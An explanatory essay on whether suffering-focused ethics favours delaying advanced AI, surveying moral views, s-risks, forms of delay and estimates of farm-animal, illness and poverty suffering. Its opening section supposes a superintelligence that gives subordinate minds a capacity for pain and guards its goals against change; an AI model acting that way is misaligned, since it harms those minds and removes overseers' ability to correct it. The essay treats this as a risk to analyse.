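# Does suffering-focused ethics favour delaying AI?

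## The question and the views that raise it

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that prioritise preventing suffering, usually severe suffering, over aims such as creating happiness. People who hold these views care about the suffering of humans and animals alive now and about suffering that future technology could cause. Advanced artificial intelligence matters for both. AI systems able to do most human intellectual work might bring cures for painful diseases and cheap substitutes for meat, but they might also entrench values that give little weight to suffering. A delay, meaning any policy that makes such systems arrive later than they otherwise would, postpones the benefits and may or may not prevent the harm.

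Delaying AI could prolong factory farming. By 2020 the meat industry was killing about 70 billion land animals a year, according to the *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, an overview from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies worst-case outcomes of AI. At that rate, about 700 billion animals would be killed during a ten-year delay, a great many of them in factory farms. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) reports an argument that earlier AI could help such animals. The argument is that people run factory farms because they are the most efficient way to produce meat, and few of them want to hurt animals, so meat grown from cell cultures could end the practice once it became more efficient. If advanced AI would have brought that technology to market ten years sooner, the delay would mean ten more years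 of animals being born into factory farms.

Now suppose there is no delay, and the builders of a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, give it goals that cover human welfare and nothing else. Sotala and Gloor point out that pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour. A superintelligence might give its worker robots or subordinate programs a capacity for pain for the same reason, and nothing in its goals would count against doing so. Humans might live very well while vast numbers of minds that nobody had thought to include suffered. If the system also protected its goals against change, the result would be lock-in, a state in which no one can any longer alter the values steering the future. Spending ten more years thinking about those goals would have been a small sacrifice compared with this outcome.

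Neither story settles the question. The farm story assumes that earlier AI would empty the farms, and the story of the indifferent superintelligence assumes that ten more years would have improved its goals. People who agree entirely about how bad suffering is disagree about both assumptions.

### Forms of suffering-focused ethics

Knutsson and Vinding, two advocates of suffering-focused views who wrote a general introduction to them in 2024, do not draw a sharp line between these views and others. They consider a view more suffering-focused the more strongly it prioritises reducing suffering over other things.

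Strict negative utilitarianism is the most extreme of these views. It holds that the right act is the one that leaves the least suffering (in some versions, the least extreme suffering), and it gives happiness no weight of its own. Many who find this plausible think that happiness is the absence of suffering, and that pleasure matters only because it drives out craving and discomfort. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) tests the idea by imagining 1,000 monks meditating in perfect contentment in a temple that will collapse and kill them in ten minutes. A button would fill their last minutes with euphoria. Pressing it seems nice but hardly urgent, whereas preventing the mild pain of 1,000 people from turning into agony does seem urgent.

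Negative-leaning consequentialism counts happiness, but gives it less weight than suffering. The value of an outcome can be written as H − kS, where H is total happiness, S is total suffering and k is a weight greater than 1. Classical utilitarianism sets k at 1. If k is 100, an act that adds one unit of suffering must add more than 100 units of happiness to be worth doing. The formula assumes that happiness and suffering can be measured in common units, but nobody has such units. The motive for the extra weight is urgency. Knutsson and Vinding observe that a starving person is in an emergency, unlike a contented person who could be happier.

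Lexical views hold that no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering, or at least some kinds of it. They compare outcomes by severe suffering first and consider happiness only to break ties. A threshold version, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Negative utilitarianism* places between the strict and weak forms, holds that happiness can outweigh suffering only up to a certain amount of suffering. Both views rest on the conviction that nothing can make up for torture. Many people would rather die painlessly at once than endure a week of the worst possible torture followed by forty years of bliss. Some would choose the torture and the bliss, but their willingness to accept this for themselves does not show that they may accept it for someone else.

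Another group of views concerns the creation of new lives. According to the Asymmetry, adding a miserable life makes the world worse, while adding a happy one is at best neutral. Given a choice between helping 1,000 miserable people on one planet and creating a million happy people on an empty one, most people who share this intuition would help the miserable people first. Unlike the views described so far, the Asymmetry does not rank suffering above the happiness of people who already exist.

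Most suffering-focused views are pluralist, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk. They prioritise reducing suffering but also value things such as rights, autonomy, achievement and happiness. They appeal to people partly because adding more of these other goods seems to matter less the more there already is, whereas each additional being in torment seems as bad as the last.

The standard objections apply much more strongly to some of these views than to others. The philosopher Thomas Hurka calls it absurd that negative utilitarianism would forgo a world of billions of ecstatic people to spare one person a brief toothache. Critics also say it would approve of killing everyone painlessly. Knutsson and Vinding dispute how much such imaginary cases prove. More usefully, they reply that many suffering-focused views include rights or prohibitions that rule out the killing. A threshold view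 also avoids the toothache objection. An argument about delay that depends on strict negative utilitarianism will therefore persuade few people, even among those who put suffering first.

### Suffering on an astronomical scale

The future with the indifferent superintelligence is an example of an s-risk, short for suffering risk. Sotala and Gloor define an s-risk as one whose adverse outcome would bring "severe suffering on an astronomical scale", vastly more than all the suffering on Earth so far. Baumann (2018) notes in *A typology of s-risks* that factory farming does not qualify, because an s-risk would have to exceed present suffering by several orders of magnitude.

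Future suffering could be that much worse because future populations could be enormous. Sotala and Gloor cite estimates that allow for 10²⁵ minds around a single star, with tens of millions of galaxies within humanity's eventual reach. If one in a billion of the minds around one such star lived in torment, that would be 10¹⁶ minds, more than a million times the number of people alive today. Even if all the others were happy, this future would count as an s-risk come true. Populations of this size would plausibly consist largely of digital minds, and philosophers disagree about whether digital minds can suffer.

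Baumann sorts s-risks by cause. Incidental s-risks arise when suffering is a by-product of something else that people or machines want. Factory farming is a smaller-scale example, and the future cases he considers include simulations of sentient characters, run for research or entertainment, and AI systems that learn through painful signals. Agential s-risks involve someone who means to cause harm, out of sadism, hatred or revenge, or as a threat to force an opponent to yield. Natural s-risks arise without any powerful agent. Wild animals already suffer from hunger, disease and predation, and the same could be true on many planets. (If humans carried wildlife to those planets, Baumann would class the result as incidental.) He finds natural s-risks the least worrying, since nothing observed so far suggests that such life is common in the universe.

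The classification matters for a decision about delay because different causes need different remedies. A ten-year delay might give people time to notice that a planned system ignores some class of minds. It is less clear how a delay would affect sadism or blackmail, and it could prolong natural suffering if nobody acquired the means to relieve it.

### What "delay" can mean

The policies described as "delaying AI" have little in common except that AI would arrive later. One is to slow development without stopping it, so that every benefit and every danger arrives somewhat later.

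A pause at a given capability lets developers continue until AI reaches that capability, then stop. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, separates the time until human-level AI is technically ready from any further wait before its release. He expects safety research to go fastest during that further wait, because researchers can then test the real system. Under many of his assumptions, the best course is to reach technical readiness quickly and then delay release for some months or a few years.

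A moratorium on superintelligence alone would forbid only the most powerful systems. Weaker AI could still help develop drugs or cultured meat, so much of the relief from suffering might arrive anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a much broader ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Bostrom describes it, the ban would cover advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms, with no fixed end date.

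Another proposal is to wait until humanity has finished reflecting on its values, so that people keep their options open and settle what matters before doing anything irreversible. But nobody has said how to tell when the reflection is over. A deeper problem is that an agent with unsettled values still has to act, and its conduct then fixes those values by default, as the Center on Long-Term Risk remarks in a footnote. Likewise, a society that is still reflecting continues to act on its existing values, including those that sustain factory farming.

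Any delay in developing AI also has victims. Bostrom compares the decision to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation, since refusing surgery is dangerous too. He writes that without superintelligence, 170,000 people die every day, and humans and animals suffer widely. At that rate, about 620 million people would die over ten years.

Bostrom's arithmetic fits a suffering-focused view less well than his analogy does. He compares an average of 40 remaining years of life without superintelligence to 1,400 years with it, and concludes that launching it raises life expectancy as long as the chance of its killing everyone stays below 97 percent (1 − 40/1,400). The calculation counts years of life, whereas a suffering-focused view would count pain, illness and grief. Death is also the worst outcome the calculation includes, so it omits futures worse than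 death. Bostrom deliberately leaves out digital minds with moral status too, and many s-risks concern such minds.

Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, offers a comparison that fits the problem better. Someone drives an injured stranger to hospital faster than usual, which slightly raises the danger to pedestrians. This seems right if it saves the stranger from chronic pain, but not if the same driving merely intensifies somebody's pleasure. By this standard, the reason for wanting AI early matters a good deal, and ending disease is a far better reason than adding happy lives. But Knutsson stipulates that the extra danger is marginal, while people disagree about how large it is with AI. Many of those exposed to it do not exist yet and cannot consent.

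### Why the usual pause debate does not answer the question

Most debate about pausing AI concerns extinction. *The standard case for delaying AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out the common reasoning. An existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all future value, while faster progress would only make a good future arrive slightly sooner, so even a tiny reduction in the risk of catastrophe is worth a long wait. AI poses such a risk, and delay can reduce it.

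The argument for delaying AI to reduce extinction risk rests almost entirely on the value that a catastrophe would destroy. Under strict negative utilitarianism, the lost happiness has no weight, and under the Asymmetry, it is no loss if happy lives never begin. Anyone who holds these views and favours delay therefore needs the further premise that delay makes s-risks less likely or less severe, which does not follow from a lower risk of extinction.

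Vinding (2024), in *Thoughts on AI pause*, criticises the debate for framing the possible outcomes as "doom vs. non-doom", where humanity losing control of AI is bad and keeping it is good. A future in which people control advanced AI and decide how to use it could also contain suffering on an enormous scale. Vinding cites Brian Tomasik, a writer on reducing suffering, who thinks there is a 52 percent chance that human-controlled AI would in expectation lead to less suffering than uncontrolled AI. This figure is a personal judgement, but someone who shares it has almost no reason to support a delay merely because it helps humans stay in charge. The Center on Long-Term Risk takes a compatible view in its guide: getting AI systems to do what people intend seems neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent s-risks.

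Extinction gets more attention than s-risks, and there is a reasonable case for this. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, says it concentrates on extinction partly because it guesses that s-risks are much less likely. The lower probability matters less to someone who thinks s-risks would be far worse than extinction. The guess may also be poorly informed, as the organisation partly admits, since it believes that fewer than 50 people in the world work explicitly on s-risks. *The case for suffering-focused AI governance*, a short programmatic post, argues that people who work on AI policy neglect s-risks too.

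Forming one's own judgement starts with choosing a moral view and a kind of delay to consider, because these determine what to count. The next step is to estimate ongoing suffering, which is the suffering that continues each year whether or not advanced AI arrives, and then the relief share, which is the fraction of that suffering that advanced AI can be expected to end. The relief share can be negative, for instance if AI makes factory farming cheaper and so expands it. The danger of badly chosen values needs a separate assessment, and after that comes the question of whether delay would reduce or increase it. It makes sense to compare the two sides numerically, and to see where the moral views disagree, only after these steps. The last step is to choose between a general pause, a narrower ban and relief that does not depend on AI.

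## Counting the suffering that continues during a delay

Estimating the suffering that continues during a delay means taking the amount in one recent year and multiplying it by the length of the delay in years. No statistical agency records suffering directly. Agricultural statistics give numbers of animals, health researchers count people and days of illness, and the World Bank counts people who consume less than a set amount. Most of the effort goes into converting these figures into something closer to time spent in pain, and some cannot be converted.

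### Animals on farms

Rosado (2026), in *Egg production kills more animals than beef, pork, and lamb combined*, reports that in 2024 people killed 79 billion chickens for meat, 14 billion chickens in egg production and 9 billion other land animals, including all cattle, pigs and sheep. That makes 102 billion. The 88 billion killed for meat alone is well above the 70 billion a year in the Center on Long-Term Risk's older guide.

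Fish and shrimp are far more numerous than land animals and much harder to count. 80,000 Hours' *Factory farming* puts the number of farmed animals in the trillions and estimates that 97.5 percent of them are in factory farms. Land animals account for about a tenth of a trillion deaths a year, so nearly all the rest must be fish, shrimp and other small creatures. Fisheries statistics record these animals by weight, so counting individuals requires a guess about average size. A million tonnes of shrimp is 100 billion animals at 10 grams each, but 50 billion at 20 grams.

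Even a perfect count of deaths would be a poor measure of suffering. Egg producers usually kill male chicks soon after hatching, because they will never lay eggs and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat. A male chick and his sister each add one death to the count, though the sister may spend more than a year in a cage. If an estimate would be the same had every animal lived well until it was killed, it measures killing rather than suffering, though killing may be wrong for other reasons.

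### Hours in pain at four intensities

Alonso and Schuck-Paim's *Cumulative Pain* proposes measuring how long animals spend in pain at different intensities. "Pain" here covers any unpleasant experience, including hunger and frustration. The Welfare Footprint Institute, which researches the welfare of farmed animals, has applied the method to chickens in detail.

Our World in Data's *Adopting slower-growing breeds of chicken would reduce animal suffering significantly* describes four levels of pain. An animal can ignore annoying pain most of the time. Hurtful pain stays on its mind and reduces its motivation, although it still eats and forages. Disabling pain is continuously distressing and makes enjoyment impossible. Excruciating pain is intolerable even for a few seconds, and many people would rather die than endure it.

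Rethink Priorities' *Interrater reliability of the Cumulative Pain Framework*, a study from a research organisation that works on animal welfare among other things, sets out the calculation. Researchers divide a harm into stages. For a trout suffocating in air, these are alarm, a build-up of carbon dioxide and acid, exhaustion, and finally fading brain activity. For each stage they estimate how long it lasts, what fraction of it the animal spends at each intensity, and the prevalence, meaning the share of animals affected. For any one intensity, the time in pain of an average animal is then:

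time = sum over all stages of (duration × fraction at that intensity × prevalence)

Suppose one stage of lameness lasts 100 waking hours, causes disabling pain for 40 percent of that time and affects a quarter of the flock. That stage adds 100 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 10 hours of disabling pain to the average bird's life. Because the inputs are uncertain, researchers give each one a range, draw thousands of random values from those ranges and report the spread of the results.

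Broilers, the chickens raised for meat, are the best case for a full example because they are so numerous and the institute has studied them closely. The Welfare Footprint Institute's *The Better Chicken Commitment* compares conventional birds, which reach 2.5 kilograms in 42 days, with a slower-growing breed that takes 56. Under the better standards, each bird avoids at least 33 hours of disabling pain, about 66 percent of what a conventional bird endures. A conventional bird therefore has about 33 ÷ 0.66 = 50 hours. Multiplying by the number of birds gives the yearly total:

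50 hours × 79 billion birds = 3.95 trillion hours of disabling pain

The method counts only waking hours, about 17 a day. The total is equivalent to 640 million birds spending every waking hour of the year in disabling pain. Slaughter hardly affects this total. In a well-run carbon dioxide system, the average broiler spends about 45 seconds in disabling pain before losing consciousness, according to the Welfare Footprint Institute's *Poultry slaughter*. Over its life, it spends roughly 4,000 times as long in such pain.

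The 50 hours include suffering by the broilers' parents, called breeders. Breeders carry the same genes for fast growth and would become obese if they ate freely, so producers severely restrict their feed. A female breeder spends at least 2,000 hours in disabling hunger, which is some 14 hours per chick if she has about 140 chicks. The most serious problem for the broilers themselves is lameness, which occurs because they put on muscle faster than their bones develop.

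The multiplication also treats all 79 billion birds as conventional ones, which overstates the total if some belong to slower-growing breeds. Counting overlapping harms separately can inflate it too. Two successive five-hour pains make ten hours, but it is unclear whether two simultaneous ones should, as the Welfare Footprint Institute's *Simultaneous affective experiences and potential for positive welfare* discusses. On the other hand, the institute left out infections, skin burns and muscle disorders, and most of its data come from northern Europe, where welfare law is stricter than in most of the world. On balance, the true figure is probably higher than 50 hours.

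It is hard to tell how much higher. The institute's range for the 33 hours runs from 13 to 53. Scaling both ends in the same way gives 20 to 80 hours per bird, or 1.6 to 6.3 trillion hours a year. This is crude, because the 66 percent is itself an estimate. Rethink Priorities also found reason to think that the institute's ranges are too narrow. It asked three poultry scientists to redo four of the institute's estimates independently from the same literature. It then scored each pair of ranges by dividing their overlap by the total length they covered. For instance, ranges of 20 to 60 and 40 to 80 hours share 20 hours out of 60 and score one third. Average scores were mostly below one half, so a value one expert considered plausible was more likely than not to fall outside another's range. With so few experts and only four harms, the test gives only a rough picture of the disagreement. The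 institute's own estimates tended to be lower than the others, which fits its stated policy of caution.

Broilers also account for only part of the suffering on farms. Moving a laying hen from a conventional cage to an aviary spares her about 275 hours of disabling pain, by the institute's estimate. If half of the 14 billion chickens killed in egg production are hens, and all of them lived in such cages, the cages would add another 1.9 trillion hours. The real figure is lower because many hens live outside cages, but a hen's life contains far more pain than a broiler's. There is no comparable estimate for the trillions of fish and shrimp as a whole.

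### Disease and missing pain relief

For human illness, the closest equivalent is "serious health-related suffering", a concept from the Lancet Commission on Global Access to Palliative Care and Pain Relief, an expert group associated with the medical journal. It covers pain, distress and severe limitation caused by life-threatening or life-limiting conditions. *Global Assessment of Palliative Care Need* (2025) reports that the commission estimated that over 61 million people experienced such suffering in 2015, for a total of at least 6 billion days, or about 98 days per person.

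*The evolution of serious health-related suffering from 1990 to 2021* (Knaul, Arreola-Ornelas and colleagues, 2025) updated this work. In 2021, 73.5 million people experienced such suffering, four fifths of them in low- and middle-income countries, according to ehospice's *Essential Palliative Care Packages*. If they too suffered for 98 days each, the year contained about 7.2 billion such days. Need has grown by 74 percent in thirty years, half of it because of population growth and half because of the spread of conditions such as cancer and dementia, according to Scimex's *Global demand for palliative care has risen by 74%*. A long delay would therefore involve more suffering than the current annual figure multiplied by the number of years.

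Estimates for children show how uncertain such numbers are. Earlier studies estimated that between 1.2 million and 21 million children need palliative care. The latest estimate, which ICPCN's *Palliative Care for Children* summarises, is 10.6 million for 2023, 96 percent of them in poorer countries.

The method was designed to measure the need for palliative care, so its totals include patients whose care is already working. In poorer countries, patients often lack effective care. According to *Towards opioid access without excess*, lack of access to opioids mainly affects over 50 million people in these countries with serious health-related suffering. *Challenges for Developing Palliative Care Services in Resource-Limited Settings of Kazakhstan* cites an older estimate that low-income countries receive 1 percent of a world supply of 380 tonnes of morphine-equivalent opioids, though adequate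 pain relief for a child costs less than a dollar a day. These people would suffer much less if they had morphine, which doctors have used for two centuries, so at least part of this burden could be relieved without AI.

The totals also omit much suffering, because they cover only conditions that threaten or shorten life. Cluster headaches do neither, yet the definition of excruciating pain includes them as an example. They would rank near the top under a view that gives priority to the worst suffering.

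### Extreme poverty

The World Bank (2026) defines extreme poverty as living on less than $3.00 a day at 2021 prices, adjusted for what money buys in each country. For a family of six, that is $675 a month in 2026 prices. By this standard, 2.3 billion people were extremely poor in 1990 and 824 million in 2024, and the World Bank estimates 811 million for 2026.

A headcount at this line does not measure how poor people are. Someone whose consumption rises from $1.00 to $2.90 a day remains in the count, while someone who goes from $2.99 to $3.01 leaves it. Hundreds of millions of people have escaped extreme poverty, but the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world* reports that the extreme poor consume on average about $1.95 a day, only 10 percent more than in 1990 and below the level of a decade ago.

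Consumption is a poor measure of suffering. Poverty causes hunger, untreated illness and the loss of children, but most poor people do not spend every day in agony, and the palliative care figures may already include those who are gravely ill. Treating each day of extreme poverty as a day of severe suffering would give nearly 300 billion days a year, about forty times the total for serious illness, but nothing in the World Bank's data supports this conversion. The total also depends on how poverty is measured. The count of people in "multidimensional" poverty in dpa-AFX's *Number Of People Living In Poverty Has Risen To 1.2 Bln* (2026) is about 50% higher than the World Bank's count of people in extreme poverty.

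Poverty estimates can also change because of new data, even when people's lives haven't changed. Between March and September 2026, the World Bank lowered its estimate of the number of people in poverty in 2024 by 22.5 million, from about 847 million to 824 million, mainly because a new survey in South Asia replaced an extrapolation. A calculation about delay that depends on a difference of this size requires more precision than the data provide.

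### Weights that change the total

Anyone who wants a single total has to decide how bad each intensity of pain is compared with the others. The same steps that gave 50 hours of disabling pain per broiler give about 330 hours of hurtful pain and 32 seconds of excruciating pain. Over a year that comes to 26 trillion hours of hurtful pain and 700 million hours of excruciating pain. Adding them up as "hours of pain" gives a total that is mostly the milder pain, and any total stated without an intensity probably contains this mistake. The mistake can also make a good reform look worse than it is, since slower-growing chickens live longer and so spend slightly more time in annoying pain.

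Which intensity of pain adds up to the largest burden depends on how each is weighted. For broilers, disabling pain is a larger burden than hurtful pain if an hour of it is ten times as bad, but a smaller one if it is five times as bad. Excruciating pain matches the disabling total only if each second of it is about 5,600 times as bad as a second of disabling pain. People who would do almost anything to escape torture may accept a weight that high, and on a lexical view no finite weight is high enough. The institute reports the intensities separately, which is the safest practice until the weights can be based on a moral view.

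Comparing species is harder still. If all 17 waking hours of each day of serious health-related suffering were disabling, which is surely too high, the human total would be about 120 billion hours a year, against 3.95 trillion for broilers. With equal weights, the broilers' burden is more than thirty times the human one, and it remains larger unless an hour of a chicken's pain counts for less than about one thirty-second of an hour of a human's. If pain is weighted by neuron count, roughly 200 million in a chicken and 86 billion in a person, the broilers' burden is less than a tenth of the human one.

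Neither weighting has much evidence for it. The definitions of intensity describe how much pain disrupts an animal's behaviour, so they don't establish whether disabling pain feels as bad to a chicken as to a human. Nobody has shown that pain increases with the number of neurons either. It is also uncertain whether shrimp feel anything. If a trillion shrimp each had one hour of disabling pain, they would add 10 billion hours at a weight of one hundredth, but 100 million at one ten-thousandth.

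The suffering of wild animals could outweigh all of this, because they are far more numerous than farmed animals and many die soon after birth. Someone who cares about suffering whatever its cause has no principled reason to leave them out. But including them makes the total depend almost entirely on creatures whose capacity to suffer is unknown. It also makes the estimates for farming less certain. In a comment on *Animal Product Impact Scales 2026* (2026), Vasco Grilo argues that farmland's effects on soil invertebrates may be much larger than the effects on farmed animals, and says he does not know whether they are good or bad. It is sensible to count wild animals separately and check whether a conclusion about delay still holds when they are included.

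The entries below are in different units, and adding them would repeat the mistakes described above.

| Burden | Estimate for one year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Land animals killed for food | 102 billion (2024) | Fairly well known, but a count of deaths |
| Broilers: disabling pain | 4 trillion hours | About 1.6 to 6.3 trillion, and probably wider |
| Broilers: hurtful pain | 26 trillion hours | Very wide; the saving from slower breeds could be zero |
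| Broilers: excruciating pain | 700 million hours | About 140 million to 1.3 billion |
| Farmed fish and shrimp | No total for hours in pain | Numbers, sentience and species weights all in doubt |
| Serious health-related suffering | 73.5 million people (2021), about 7 billion days | Days scaled up from 2015; includes people receiving care |
| Extreme poverty | 811 million people (2026) | A projection; measures consumption |
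| Wild animals | No usable total | Could exceed every other entry |

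## How much of that suffering earlier AI would end

Much ongoing suffering would continue even if advanced AI arrived early, and a delay costs only the part that AI would have ended sooner. The relief share expresses that part as a fraction of the whole, which gives:

cost of one year's delay = yearly burden × relief share

Broilers endure about 4 trillion hours of disabling pain a year. If advanced AI would end a tenth of that, a ten-year delay would mean 4 trillion more hours of such pain. Multiplying the whole burden by ten years gives 40 trillion, which assumes that AI would end all of this pain as soon as it arrived. The typical mistake in arguments against delay is to multiply the amount of suffering by the number of years without accounting for AI's effect on it. If AI would instead increase the pain by a tenth, the conclusion would reverse, since a ten-year delay would spare chickens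 4 trillion hours.

Relief from AI would also take time to reach people, but this lag does not by itself reduce the harm of delay. Suppose AI arrives in 2030 and leads to a cure that reaches patients in 2040. If AI arrives in 2040 instead, the cure reaches them in 2050, ten years later. The lag matters because other research continues in the meantime. If scientists without advanced AI would have delivered the same cure in 2045, the delay makes patients wait only five more years, and if they would have delivered it in 2038, the delay makes no difference. The relief share should also exclude relief from AI tools already in use, unless the delay would take them away.

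### Disease

The general case against delay starts from a shortage of researchers. Tens of thousands of scientists work on the major diseases, and many useful questions have nobody working on them. AI systems able to do the same work could run as hundreds of millions of copies. On this argument, a cure for cancer that ordinary research would find in 2200 might arrive within years of such systems being built. The systems could also work on cheaper food or better substitutes for meat, so a delay would prolong many kinds of suffering. Some people accept this argument and still want to slow AI development, because they think the risk of catastrophe is too high.

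More researchers would not remove every bottleneck. Covid vaccines, for example, took much longer to test and manufacture than to design. Very capable AI might shorten those stages too, for instance by predicting side effects so reliably that regulators accept smaller trials. But regulators would probably want years of evidence before trusting those predictions.

So far, AI has brought large gains in the early stages of drug development. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target protein and design the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* reports that getting from the target to a candidate for preclinical testing took about 18 months, compared with the usual three to five years. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that in a 12-week trial with 71 patients,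 those on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air than before, while those on placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. The result is promising, but the trial was small and short. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had dosed the first patient in a phase 3 trial, the large final test before a company applies for approval.

The time saved was between 1.5 and 3.5 years. Developing a drug can take up to 15 years (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*), so even instant discovery would remove only a fifth to a third of the wait. Most candidates also fail. According to US Food and Drug Administration figures in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, about 70 percent of drugs pass phase 1, 33 percent of those pass phase 2, and 25 to 30 percent of the remainder pass phase 3, which leaves 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs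 that enter trials. If AI chose targets so well that twice as many drugs passed phase 2, twice as many would reach patients, which would probably do more good than faster chemistry.

There is little sign yet that AI is ending suffering through new drugs. Bilodeau reports that AI-developed drugs tend to do better than others in phase 1, which mainly tests safety, but may not keep this advantage in later phases. One candidate for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, never got beyond an early trial. As of October 2026, no drug discovered or designed by AI had full approval in the United States. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, for the skin disease psoriasis. Gardner's *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (2026) describes a trial in which it beat an established rival. The regulator should decide on it in March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide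 on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Even zasocitinib may not count as an AI drug, since its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation.

These drugs are weak evidence about what future AI could do, because much less capable systems helped to design them years ago. They are better evidence that most of the relief may need only narrow AI (tools built for one kind of task), which is a different reply to the case against delay. A pause on general systems would not have stopped anyone from designing rentosertib. The relief share for a delay is therefore the relief expected from all advanced AI minus the relief that the remaining tools would bring anyway. If all advanced AI would end 30 percent of the suffering from serious illness and narrow tools alone would end 20 percent, the delay adds suffering equal to 10 percent of the burden each year.

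Nobody knows how much of the relief would come from narrow tools and how much from general systems. Narrow tools can propose molecules, but the general case against delay concerns all of research, including planning trials and interpreting unexpected results. Someone who thinks scientific labour is the main constraint should expect much more from general systems than from molecule design.

### Remedies that already exist

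Much of the suffering from illness could be relieved without any new discovery. Of the 73.5 million people with serious health-related suffering, roughly two thirds live in poorer countries and lack adequate access to opioids. The obstacles include restrictive drug laws, unreliable supply and a lack of staff trained to prescribe. AI could help to train nurses or predict shortages, but a government that fears addiction can still refuse to import morphine.

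Poverty raises the same difficulty. The 811 million people in extreme poverty fall short of the World Bank's line by $1.05 a day on average. Closing the gap would take:

811 million × $1.05 × 365 days = $311 billion a year

This figure is in dollars adjusted for local prices and assumes that every payment reaches the right person at no cost, but it is well under 1 percent of world output. The world could already afford to end extreme poverty by this measure, so anyone who argues that AI will end it by making the world richer has to explain why the new wealth would reach people whom existing wealth has not reached.

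AI could plausibly reduce poverty by making food, medicine and electricity much cheaper, which would help poor people without anybody deciding to help them. Countries may also be more willing to give if it takes a smaller share of their income. One that won't give up half a percent might give up a hundredth of a percent. But AI could also replace the workers whose labour poor countries export, while the profits go to the owners of computing power elsewhere. Growth since 1990 did very little for those still below the poverty line, and growth from AI might miss them too.

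Ordinary progress is unlikely to end extreme poverty soon. The estimated number of extremely poor people fell by 13 million between 2024 and 2026, or about 0.8 percent a year. At that pace, the number would fall by less than a tenth during a ten-year delay. If AI would solve the distribution problem, the delay would therefore lose almost the full ten years of relief.

### Cheaper substitutes and cheaper animals

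AI could reduce the suffering of farmed animals by making good substitutes for meat, but it could also increase that suffering by making the animals cheaper to raise. An estimate of how much suffering AI would end will be too high if it includes only the substitutes.

Cultivated meat, grown from animal cells, seems well suited to automated research. The relevant cells often divide every 20 to 70 hours, so a laboratory can test many recipes quickly. *TAI-driven clean meat won't solve the problem* (2026) estimates a more than 20 percent chance that transformative AI (AI that changes society drastically) will show, within about 15 years, how to make cultivated meat that competes on price, taste and convenience. Companies would still have to build factories and persuade people to eat the meat.

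McKay (2026), in *Cultivated meat isn't necessarily a solved problem under AGI*, goes through these later steps. By one estimate she cites, producing just 0.3 percent of the world's projected meat supply in 2030 would take 11 to 44 times the drug industry's present capacity in bioreactors, the tanks in which cells grow. Seven American states have banned the product, as have Italy and Hungary. To show how the obstacles combine, she assigns illustrative chances of 95 percent to solving the science, 85 percent to affordable manufacturing, 50 percent to faster regulation, 40 percent to weaker political opposition and 70 percent to acceptance by consumers:

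0.95 × 0.85 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.11

The 11 percent depends heavily on treating the steps as independent, and McKay does not offer it as a forecast. If the human obstacles instead tend to disappear together, so that regulators and consumers accept the change whenever political opposition eases, the chance is 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.40, or 32 percent. McKay notes that success at one step can also make another less likely, since successful manufacturing might frighten farmers into lobbying harder. Bans can also come and go for decades, which a single multiplication does not describe well.

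The essay *AI probably won’t make factory farms obsolete* reaches the same 32 percent by a different method. It multiplies an 80 percent chance that cultivated meat becomes possible after transformative AI by a 40 percent chance that cultivated meat, or another technology that doesn't use living animals, then provides most meat. The second figure is low because the robots and cheap energy that would make cultivated meat affordable would also make chicken cheaper. If a rich person could eat conventional meat for a year for $10 or cultivated meat for $10.25, price would hardly affect the choice, and many people prefer food that seems natural. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, to whom the essay responds, puts the second figure at 70 percent, which raises the overall chance to 56 percent.

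Neither total is yet the share of suffering that earlier AI would end. Replacing "most meat" would leave some animals on farms, and the share depends on which ones. Cultivated meat has a cost advantage because animals use energy on bones, movement and thought. Small animals waste less feed than large ones, so beef is an easier target than shrimp. If cultivated steak succeeded and cultivated chicken did not, the tonnage of conventional meat could fall considerably while the broilers' 4 trillion hours stayed almost the same. The substitutes might also replace each other. Bry-Chevalier (2025) argues in *Cultivating doubt* that cultivated meat would compete mainly with other alternative proteins.

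Farms already use AI. In precision livestock farming, sensors track animals' feeding, movement, sounds or temperature, and software adjusts their conditions or alerts the farmer. Lewis Bollard, who worked on farm animal welfare at the funder Open Philanthropy, describes systems that listen for chickens in distress and prompt sows to move before they crush their piglets. He also describes a Microsoft system that helped a shrimp producer raise output per acre by 50 percent, presumably by packing the shrimp closer together. He believes applications like the shrimp system are far more common.

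Total suffering depends on the number of animals and how much each one suffers. Feed accounts for 60 to 70 percent of costs in many livestock operations, so software that saves feed can lower prices and raise sales. Suppose people buy 5 percent more chicken as a result. If sensors also catch diseases early and reduce each bird's pain by 10 percent, total pain falls by 5.5 percent (1.05 × 0.90 = 0.945). If farmers instead use the sensors to keep birds closer together and each bird suffers 10 percent more, total pain rises by 15.5 percent. Pain per bird must fall by nearly 5 percent just to offset the extra birds.

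The industry's record supports the pessimistic version. Bollard observes that meat producers quickly adopted antibiotics and mechanised slaughter but largely shunned technologies that mainly benefit animals, such as determining the sex of chicks before they hatch. Tucker Davis writes in a forum comment that China now has 26-storey pig farms run with AI, which illustrates how dense farming can become but doesn't measure how the pigs fare. *How should we adapt animal advocacy to near-term AGI?* warns that more capable systems could spread such methods across millions of farms before campaigners had time to respond.

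Greater wealth could instead reduce animal suffering. Animals on factory farms live badly largely because better treatment costs money, and the essay that gives the 32 percent figure suggests that very rich societies might pay for it without noticing the expense. But Bollard thinks the world can already afford to end factory farming many times over, and breeding slower-growing chickens doesn't require advanced AI.

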